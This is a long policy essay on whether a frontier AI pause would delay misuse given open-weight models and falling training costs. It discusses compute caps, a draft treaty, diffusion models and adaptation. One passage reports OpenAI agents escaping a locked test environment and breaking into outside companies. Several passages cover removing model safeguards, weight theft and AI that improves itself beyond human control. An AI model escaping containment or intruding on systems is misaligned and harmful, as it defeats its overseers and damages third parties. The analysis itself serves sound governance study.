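# Whether Pausing Frontier AI Reduces Misuse When Open-Weight Models Follow Months Behind

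## What a pause would stop, and how misuse could still grow

Under a proposed pause on frontier AI, the companies building the most capable models would stop training stronger ones for a time. Some supporters fear that humans will lose control of such systems, some want time for society to adapt, and some worry that criminals, terrorists or hostile states will use AI to do serious harm. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting in September 2026. Within days, experts in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

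People can misuse AI without the newest model from a leading company. Other developers publish models that are somewhat behind the best ones and that anyone can download. A pause among the leading companies would not affect the copies people already have.

### Why a developer can withdraw some models and not others

A model of this kind is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training sets the weights by running the model on a very large amount of text and other data and adjusting them slightly whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by stages that use fewer resources and refine the result. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across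 all these stages, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Training a model with more compute generally makes it more capable, but also costs more. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason so few companies make frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date. Running a finished model costs far less than making one, and anyone who has the weights can run it without paying for the training.

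With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and the user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and change it. (People often call such models "open source". Strictly, that would mean publishing the training data and code as well, which most developers don't do. For misuse it hardly matters, since the weights are enough to run a model and alter it.)

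Developers have more control over closed models because every request passes through their service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the measures that depend on this: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as people find holes in them, controlling who gets access, and withdrawing the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these measures. The published model still has its training to refuse harmful requests, but more training can undo that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on published weights as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risk after release as international and irreversible.

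Websites that host models can take a file down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, though a determined person will find another copy. Licences are less effective at preventing misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. These limits don't make publishing weights a mistake in general, because it lets researchers inspect models and lets people with little money adapt models they could never have trained.

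Here, a dangerous capability is one that would let someone cause serious harm they could not otherwise cause. When such a capability first appears in a closed model, the developer can keep it behind safeguards for a while. The preparation window is the time people have to build defences between that first appearance and the capability becoming widely available.

### Four things that go by the name of a pause

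*Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. At least four different policies are called a pause, and each would let different people continue working on AI.

The simplest pause is for one company to stop training stronger models. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a lab could do this immediately, but that it would accomplish much less than a coordinated stop, since it would mostly change who the front-runner is. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it looks right for misuse. Every other developer, closed or open, would continue, and the company's existing models would stay on sale. If the company was in the lead, its pause would delay a new dangerous capability by at most its lead over the next developer.

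A frontier pause is a stop at all the leading developers. Favaro and Clark think it would take several well-resourced labs in several countries, stopping under the same conditions and able to verify that the others had stopped, which is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers, ties the stop to tests. When a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development, the other developers hear of it and pause related work, and they resume only after analysing the capability and putting precautions in place. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants frontier development stopped by law and sees no need to ban open weights along with it. The worry there is AI that improves itself, not misuse, so the narrowness makes sense on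 its own terms. (danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and discloses it.)

A frontier pause doesn't stop followers, the developers some way behind the frontier, from training and publishing models. Academic researchers can keep improving methods, and the paused companies can keep selling access to their existing models. The term "frontier pause" also leaves unclear whom the pause binds, which matters a good deal for misuse. If it binds a list of named companies, a follower that catches up can overtake them. If it binds any developer that reaches a certain level of capability, the follower has to stop there too, though perhaps only after publishing a model just below that level.

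A legal cap on training compute limits the size of the training run, whoever carries it out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the machinery for such a cap a "Compute Pause Button". The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants superintelligent AI postponed, possibly for decades. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could still use existing AI and keep small groups of chips outside monitored facilities, up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in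 2025.

What a compute cap would stop depends on where it is set. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so their treaty would make it illegal to repeat those runs. A cap just above the largest run to date would let open-weight developers keep scaling up until they reached it. Under either cap, developers could still improve their methods and data. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a compute limit will not pause AI development even if it is below what developers commonly use now, and allows for states that never sign. Scher and colleagues agree that a compute cap doesn't stop methods from improving, so their treaty also restricts research. A broad pause is one that also covers developers behind the frontier, and perhaps open releases, chips or efficiency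 research.

Finally, a developer can carry on training but withhold the resulting model from the public. Its staff can still use the stronger model, including to build the next one, and someone may try to steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would get the model without working safeguards. However, withholding a model prevents outsiders from distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs, because they can't query it. A pause in training, by contrast, normally leaves the best existing models on sale, where followers can learn from them.

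### Three routes to misuse during a frontier pause

Suppose a leading company's newest closed model can break into a hospital's network and shut it down without human help, which no earlier model could do. All the leading developers now pause, and suppose, generously, that the company's safeguards hold. Others could still gain this ability. A company outside the pause could train an equally capable model and publish the weights. Better methods and cheaper chips could make the training run affordable for a criminal gang. Even if nobody trains a new model, people could work out how to get the same attack from a weaker one they downloaded last year.

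Somebody has to choose to publish the follower's open-weight model, and a government or the company's own safety staff might talk them out of it.

Cheaper training needs no such decision. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out how it works with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f_h*(*i*), where *f_h* stands for the price performance of hardware. That budget yields a model of performance *p* = *f_a*(*b*), where *f_a* stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. Put together,

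*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. For a fixed *p*, the investment needed falls, so more actors can afford that performance; Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For a fixed *i*, each actor gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. A cap on training compute limits only *b*. Someone working under the cap still gains from every improvement in algorithms, and cheaper chips still allow more people to reach the cap. Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, which rises smoothly, from capabilities, which can appear abruptly. The model a gang can afford might therefore be useless for the hospital attack for a long time, then become good enough after one more modest improvement.

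Of the ways misuse could grow during a pause, developers have the least control over users getting more from weights already released. Users can train a downloaded model further on a narrow task, add software that lets it plan and use tools (scaffolding), or give it more computation for each problem. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use. Any given set of weights has a limit to what it can do, but nobody can determine that limit from the weights on the day of release.

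### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Much of the dispute over pausing depends on what "better methods" means. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that with better algorithms or data, a developer needs less training compute for the same capability, or gets more capability from the same compute. In practice, a method can provide one of these gains without the other, although the simplest picture treats them as the same improvement.

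Suppose the first model capable of the hospital attack took 100 units of training compute, and someone later matches it with 10. This is catch-up progress, a fall in the compute needed for something a model has already done. If a developer then uses the new methods with 100 units, the resulting model might also be able to bring down a national bank, which no model could do before. That would be frontier progress, a rise in the best capability reachable with the same compute. But the new methods might add almost no new capability at 100 units, in which case catch-up progress would have been fast and frontier progress slow.

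*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, gives reasons to expect catch-up progress to differ from progress at the frontier. Unlike a developer at the frontier, a follower can use the leading model to generate training data, knows that the goal is attainable, and may know something about how the leader reached it. But if extra compute has diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms could be worth more there than anywhere else. Some improvements are also scale-dependent, saving more compute in larger training runs, so small developers benefit less than large ones.

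Catch-up progress is enough for the hospital attack because the capability already exists and can spread without new discoveries at the frontier. It is not enough for the bank attack because no model has that capability yet. A follower would have to make frontier progress of its own or use more compute than anyone has so far, and a frontier pause would stop the biggest spenders from trying either. So people who think the dangerous capabilities already exist in closed models should expect less from a pause than people who think they are still to come.

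The question is how many months a pause would delay the day when a malicious actor can use a given dangerous capability without safeguards. The delay varies with the capability and with the actor's money and skill, and it is zero for a capability that some open-weight model already has. If an actor could get the capability by more than one route, the delay lasts only until the first route opens. Suppose a pause put off the first open-weight model capable of the hospital attack by two years, but a gang could afford to train its own nine months after that model would otherwise have appeared. The pause would then delay that gang by nine months.

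## The case that a pause delays misuse, and how wide it would have to be

People who expect a pause to delay misuse start from the fact that nobody can download, steal or copy a capability that no model has. As long as no model can bring down a national bank, criminals have no such model to steal, followers have none to distil, and no company has to keep safeguards working against everyone who tries to get round them. Once such a model exists, one failure can release the capability permanently. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterwards, they argue, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is far more invasive. Their main fear is that humans will lose control of superhuman AI, but they count misuse among the other risks a halt would reduce.

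The case also depends on followers needing hints and training data from leading models. If the leaders stop, followers can keep learning from the last frontier model for a while, but then they have to make advances themselves and pay for their own failed experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to agree. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he asked in July 2026 for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models. That request would make little sense if Chinese developers could do as well without those chips and techniques.

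Suppose the leading developers would build the first model capable of the bank attack three months from now, and a follower would publish an equally capable open-weight model eight months later, in month 11. Now suppose the leaders pause for two years. If the follower can't get past the frontier without them, the closed model arrives in month 27 and the open-weight model in month 35, so the pause delays misuse by the full two years. If the follower needs nothing from the leaders, it still publishes in month 11 and the pause doesn't delay misuse at all. Defenders would then also lose the eight months in which only a closed model had the capability. A supporter of a frontier pause has to believe that followers are closer to the first case than to the second.

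### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, made the company the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, but they did not ask anyone to stop that day. Quartz reports that Clark, speaking on CNN that evening, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

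Their reasons concern AI that improves itself. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The length of the tasks that models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. If this continues, AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors, which the essay calls recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark don't think this is inevitable, but if it happens, small faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. They want a pause to give society time to keep up, along with research on making AI do what people intend.

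Favaro and Clark attach other conditions besides the joint, verified stop in several countries described above. The parties would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's promises, but note that such arrangements took decades to build, longer than they think AI allows. If the means of verification existed, Favaro and Clark "expect" that Anthropic would slow down or pause, provided the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

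They reject a pause by one company, adding that it would not start the wider deliberation they want, and warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February the company dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

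Misuse plays a very small part in the essay. Favaro and Clark mention that people could use much more productive organisations for mass surveillance and for influence operations tailored to each individual. When they discuss a pause, the "bad actor" they have in mind is a developer who races ahead in secret, and they never discuss open-weight models. Anthropic has discussed those models elsewhere. In a statement from the summer of 2026, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it wrote about such models being "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks", called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights. The essay therefore argues for a frontier pause, but Favaro and Clark don't claim that the pause would keep dangerous capabilities from criminals. Their warning about the least cautious developers even counts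 against that claim, since a follower that ignores the pause and publishes its weights would be one of them.

### OpenAI's position and the law on competition

OpenAI had set out a different position the day before. In a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* quotes, it wrote that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules, and that no single lab or interest group should set the pace. Four days after Anthropic's essay, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to Anthropic's position in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when safety work and society needed time. But one of the three main goals they named for OpenAI was to build an automated AI researcher,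 the kind of system that had led Favaro and Clark to ask for a way to slow development.

Nolan reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up interest before a stock market listing. The company had just filed confidential papers for the listing, at a valuation of $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing. The suspicion may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether a pause would delay misuse.

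American law is a more practical obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and that courts usually condemn a deal among competitors to limit output, whatever its purpose. A joint promise to stop developing products looks a lot like such a deal. Companies could avoid the problem by each deciding alone, but then none would be committed to pausing. To prove an illegal agreement, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold. Public safety may be no defence, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, but companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. A law requiring developers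 to stop at a specified level of capability would largely remove the difficulty, because they would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with competitors, but in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming.

Even so, support for slowing down grew over the summer. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the tools to slow the automation of AI research and asks the US government to back an international effort to develop them. IFP, an American think tank, proposes ways to start building these tools, including a government-industry consortium to test verification technology and a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully check. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. *AI rivals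 found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the remaining obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. Even the frontier pause, the easier of the two kinds, was therefore not yet possible.

### What a frontier pause assumes about followers

If the leading developers stopped, others would first catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to reach the frontier in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the existing frontier, not the further progress that the bank attack would require. A frontier pause can therefore delay a new capability by more than the open-weight lag, but only if followers slow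 down once nobody is ahead of them. Whether they would is an empirical question that turns on how much they depend on the leaders.

The best existing models normally stay on sale during a pause, so followers can keep distilling them until they have learned what they can. A government that wanted the pause to slow followers sooner would also have to restrict access to existing models, or at least stop anyone from querying them on an industrial scale.

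A follower's arrival at the frontier could also end the pause. Anthropic's offer to stop depends on the other developers "at or near the frontier" stopping too. A company eight months behind when the pause begins is not one of them, but eight months later it may be. If it then refuses to join, the condition fails and the others have a reason to resume. On those terms, a pause might last only about as long as the lag of the first follower that refuses, so followers would have to be willing to join as well as dependent on the leaders. A developer whose business or national strategy depends on releasing strong models has less reason to join than a company that already sells the best one.

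### The limits in MIRI's treaty

Scher and colleagues expect that any developer left outside a halt will carry on, so their proposed treaty covers everyone. It bans training runs over 10^24 FLOP and puts those over 10^22 under supervision. Before a supervised run, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve in writing. The developer may use only methods from an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying capabilities.

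The treaty also limits hardware, because anyone who wanted to cheat would need chips. Its limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster includes chips in different places if fast connections link them or they work on a task together, so an owner can't evade it by splitting a large cluster into small ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its peak speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the treaty's lower limit, and two years to perform 10^24, its upper limit.

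Better methods would undo this arrangement. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes *C*₀ operations to train today, an equally capable one will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 3^*t*

after *t* years. Applied to their own limits, this gives the following picture of a treaty that restricts compute but lets research continue.

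| Years of progress | Compute to match a model that took 10^24 FLOP at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days |

A little after the fourth year, the run drops below 10^22 FLOP and no longer needs approval. To keep the same level of protection, the treaty body would have to divide its limits by three every year. The largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than a single chip after three. Eventually the treaty would have to cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think it would be wrong to try. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the rate MIRI later suggested for catch-up progress,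 the run would drop below the threshold in little more than one year instead of four. Progress can also come in jumps. By an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of progress at the usual rate.

The treaty's limits would weaken before it begins because training is becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expected models of that size to be safe with the methods of mid-2025. If efficiency triples each year, a run of that size in December 2026 should produce a model roughly as capable as one that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which is their estimate for gpt-oss-120B. They foresaw this and made the limits adjustable. But they expect states to start with declarations and exchanges of information and to ban large training runs only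 in the third stage, and the final limits will have to be lower the longer the early stages take.

For this reason they want to restrict research too, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Member states would ban work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across scattered computers and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Publishing, teaching or funding banned research would be illegal. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But by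 their estimate about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them could find a method that makes training cheaper. They admit that a small group with ordinary hardware would be especially hard to detect.

### Enforcing a broad pause, and its price

A broad pause would require finding the chips that people already own. The draft treaty gives each state 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues write that intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, yet their treaty sets the limit at 16. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company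 ASML builds the machines that print them. Chips that could reliably report on their own use may be two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

This scheme's central weakness is that a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty promises asylum.

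Members would begin with export controls and sanctions against states outside the treaty. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence. A start-up in a country that never signed could fall under that clause by training an open-weight model the size of gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues defend the threat of force as a deterrent, and cite the sanctions and strikes against Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. They also mention North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its programme despite sanctions.

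Scher and colleagues acknowledge many drawbacks to their treaty. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres, and the United States would give up its lead. Giving up that lead is a serious obstacle because, as Huamani and Chan put it, the White House doesn't want the country to lose its edge over China. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but think it would appear if leaders understood the danger of extinction.

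That answer is much weaker when the aim is only to delay misuse. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of authoritarian abuse because they think the present course, which would leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence, is worse. They accept the use of force because the alternative might be everyone's death. Someone who doesn't share those fears, and mainly wants to keep a hacking tool from criminals for another two years, would have to justify the same inspections, research bans and possible airstrikes by that delay alone. Few governments would accept such measures for that purpose, though some might if the tool could be used to make a pandemic.

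### What even a broad pause leaves in place

None of the treaty's fifteen articles deals with publishing model weights, and a developer that trained a model within the limits could presumably put it online. An appendix of suggested early steps includes an agreement between the United States and China on standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological or similar weapons. Scher and colleagues write that it is not feasible to prevent the use of models that people can already download. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them.

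The treaty tries instead to limit how much people can improve old models. It bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP. By the proposal's own figures, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach that in about 73 days, so the hardware rule protects this limit much less than it protects the limit on new models. Further training below 10^22 FLOP, or a week on the same chips, needs no permission, and that is probably plenty to undo a model's refusals. The research restrictions don't cover better prompting, because it doesn't change the weights, yet it could make an old model perform much better on a dangerous task. The treaty body would watch for such discoveries but could not take the model back.

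A broad pause therefore works best against capabilities that no model has yet, and some hacking capabilities already exist. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use by defenders. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Those were closed models, and a pause could still affect how soon open-weight models match them. Some attacks don't need such capable models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Nicolas Papernot's team at the University of Toronto made a computer worm in a laboratory with an open-source AI tool that developers can get and modify cheaply. The worm changes its hacking strategy as it spreads from device to device.

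## The case that dangerous capabilities spread anyway

MIRI's treaty would have to keep lowering its limits because training keeps getting cheaper. Many researchers conclude that governments can delay a dangerous capability from becoming widely available but can't prevent it, so most effort should go into preparing for it. Altman has said something similar about the safeguards on closed models. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he told developers in January that AI security had to move from "blocking" to "resilience", because society can't count on labs to block everything they should.

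### How a capability reaches people with less money

Pilz and colleagues use their two functions, one for hardware price and one for algorithmic efficiency, to model how three kinds of developer reach a single ability, "Capability X". Large compute investors spend heavily to lead. Secondary actors spend a good deal but don't try to lead, and compute-limited actors, such as individuals or academic groups, have very little to spend. They assume that each developer has a constant budget, benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and uses only models it trains itself. A model gains Capability X once its performance passes a certain level.

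At first, nobody can afford to train a model with Capability X. Efficiency gains then improve everyone's models, but only the large investor's model passes the threshold. After another round of improvements, the secondary actor can train a model with Capability X, and after a third, so can an individual. This is the access effect. Meanwhile, the performance effect has taken the large investor well past X, perhaps to a more dangerous Capability Y. Large investors can therefore keep their lead while X spreads, and they usually encounter each new danger first.

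The paper's main example of falling costs is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by what they show. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Around that time, the price performance of AI chips was doubling about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the compute needed about every nine months. Together, those trends would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, fairly close to the actual 200-fold fall. Language models also got cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could train a model that matched GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

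Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and now keep their best methods secret, and both trends widen their lead. But the lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves accuracy there.

Their policy advice is based on the largest investors encountering dangerous capabilities first. Governments should oversee these investors, have them test their models for such capabilities and make them share the results, so that everyone else gets some warning. Developers should not publish the weights of advanced models, because that ends the warning period immediately. Defenders should use the period, and those investors' better models, to find weaknesses before attackers do. Where a capability favours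 attackers too strongly, governments may have to restrict it, possibly with moratoria on some kinds of research.

A coordinated pause is only a small part of this plan. Pilz and colleagues think it would probably work only while few actors have the capability. As the access effect gives more actors the capability, a long pause would require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even that might not be enough.

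### Whether small budgets catch up

In this model the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely. But Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that under current training methods the leaders' advantage will shrink to almost nothing, because extra compute has diminishing returns. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.57-fold each year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a training run. Each year, better hardware multiplies both developers' effective compute by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by a further 2.8.

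They measure performance by loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly and low when it predicts it well. In their formula,

*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

*C* is effective compute, meaning raw compute scaled up for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the loss that no model can get rid of. The small exponent expresses the diminishing returns. To halve the rest of the loss, a developer needs nearly 90 times as much compute. With their figures, that removable part of the loss develops like this:

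| Year | Leader's spending on a run | Leader's removable loss | Removable loss at $1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 7 | $7.4 million | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks a little after year three and then closes, although by year ten the leader spends 340,000 times as much. (With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.)

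The small developer is nevertheless falling further behind in time. On the same assumptions, whatever the leader reaches after *t* years, the $1,000 developer reaches after

*t* × ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) / ln(1.4 × 2.8) ≈ 1.93*t*

years. It gets the leader's year-five model 4.7 years late and the year-ten model 9.3 years late. A gang with $1 million to spend would get the year-ten model a little over four years late. For misuse this delay matters more than the gap in loss, since the gang only has to reach the level at which the attack works.

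Convergence also depends on what models learn from. Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to models approximating a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited number of skills. They are unsure whether convergence holds when models learn by trial and error or from data generated by other models, since such models can pick up skills that aren't in any human text. Those methods now account for much of the progress at the frontier, so the assumption of a fixed body of text looks weaker than it did in 2025. Their evidence from real models was already mixed. Among models that cost about the same to use, the best came close to the best models at any price, but among models of the same size, the gap to the leaders seemed to stay constant or grow.

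A follow-up from the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, shows that convergence depends on the measure too. Suppose the effective compute of two developers grows by factors of *a* and *b* each year, with *b* > *a* > 1. A measure of performance *P* converges if

*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0

as the years *t* go by. Any measure with an upper limit converges, because both developers eventually come up against the limit. A measure without one converges, under mild conditions, only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. A chess program's share of wins against humans has a limit, so any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. The length of the tasks that a model can complete has no such limit, and there the leaders can stay ahead.

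Fogelson and colleagues think the harm from some dangerous capabilities depends mostly on whether a model passes a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement adds little, and many small developers may eventually build such a model. But the number of targets or the speed of an attack may have no upper limit. The ability to shut down one hospital should therefore spread, while the ability to shut down every hospital in a country at once might stay with whoever has the most computing power.

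### What to do before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks this confuses two kinds of policy target. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few largest computing clusters, but to stop novices from hacking the power grid it has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. By her account, something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer".

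Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by monitoring the big enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

The adaptation buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a capability, possibly before any model has it. Better forecasts and delays in wide availability therefore both lengthen the buffer. Toner judged in 2025 that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She would have governments use the buffer to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and to get the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for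 synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She isn't an expert in either field and offers only a sketch, but most of these measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by when they take effect. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. A pause acts on the first step and a ban on open weights acts on the second. Adaptation assumes that both steps will happen and intervenes later, through avoidance, defence or remedy. For the hospital attack, avoidance could mean international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, so that fewer people try. Defence would include patching the hospital's network before anyone breaks in. Remedy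 would include backup power and rehearsed plans for restoring the systems, so that patients survive a successful attack.

Bernardi and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for not relying on the first two steps. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Each new developer is another for governments to supervise, and some developers will leave out safeguards. Restrictions also affect harmless users, since a model that won't discuss viruses is less useful to students and medical researchers. Still, they want adaptation to complement restrictions, not replace them. They recommend releasing frontier models in stages, so that people can see how a small group uses a model before everyone gets it.

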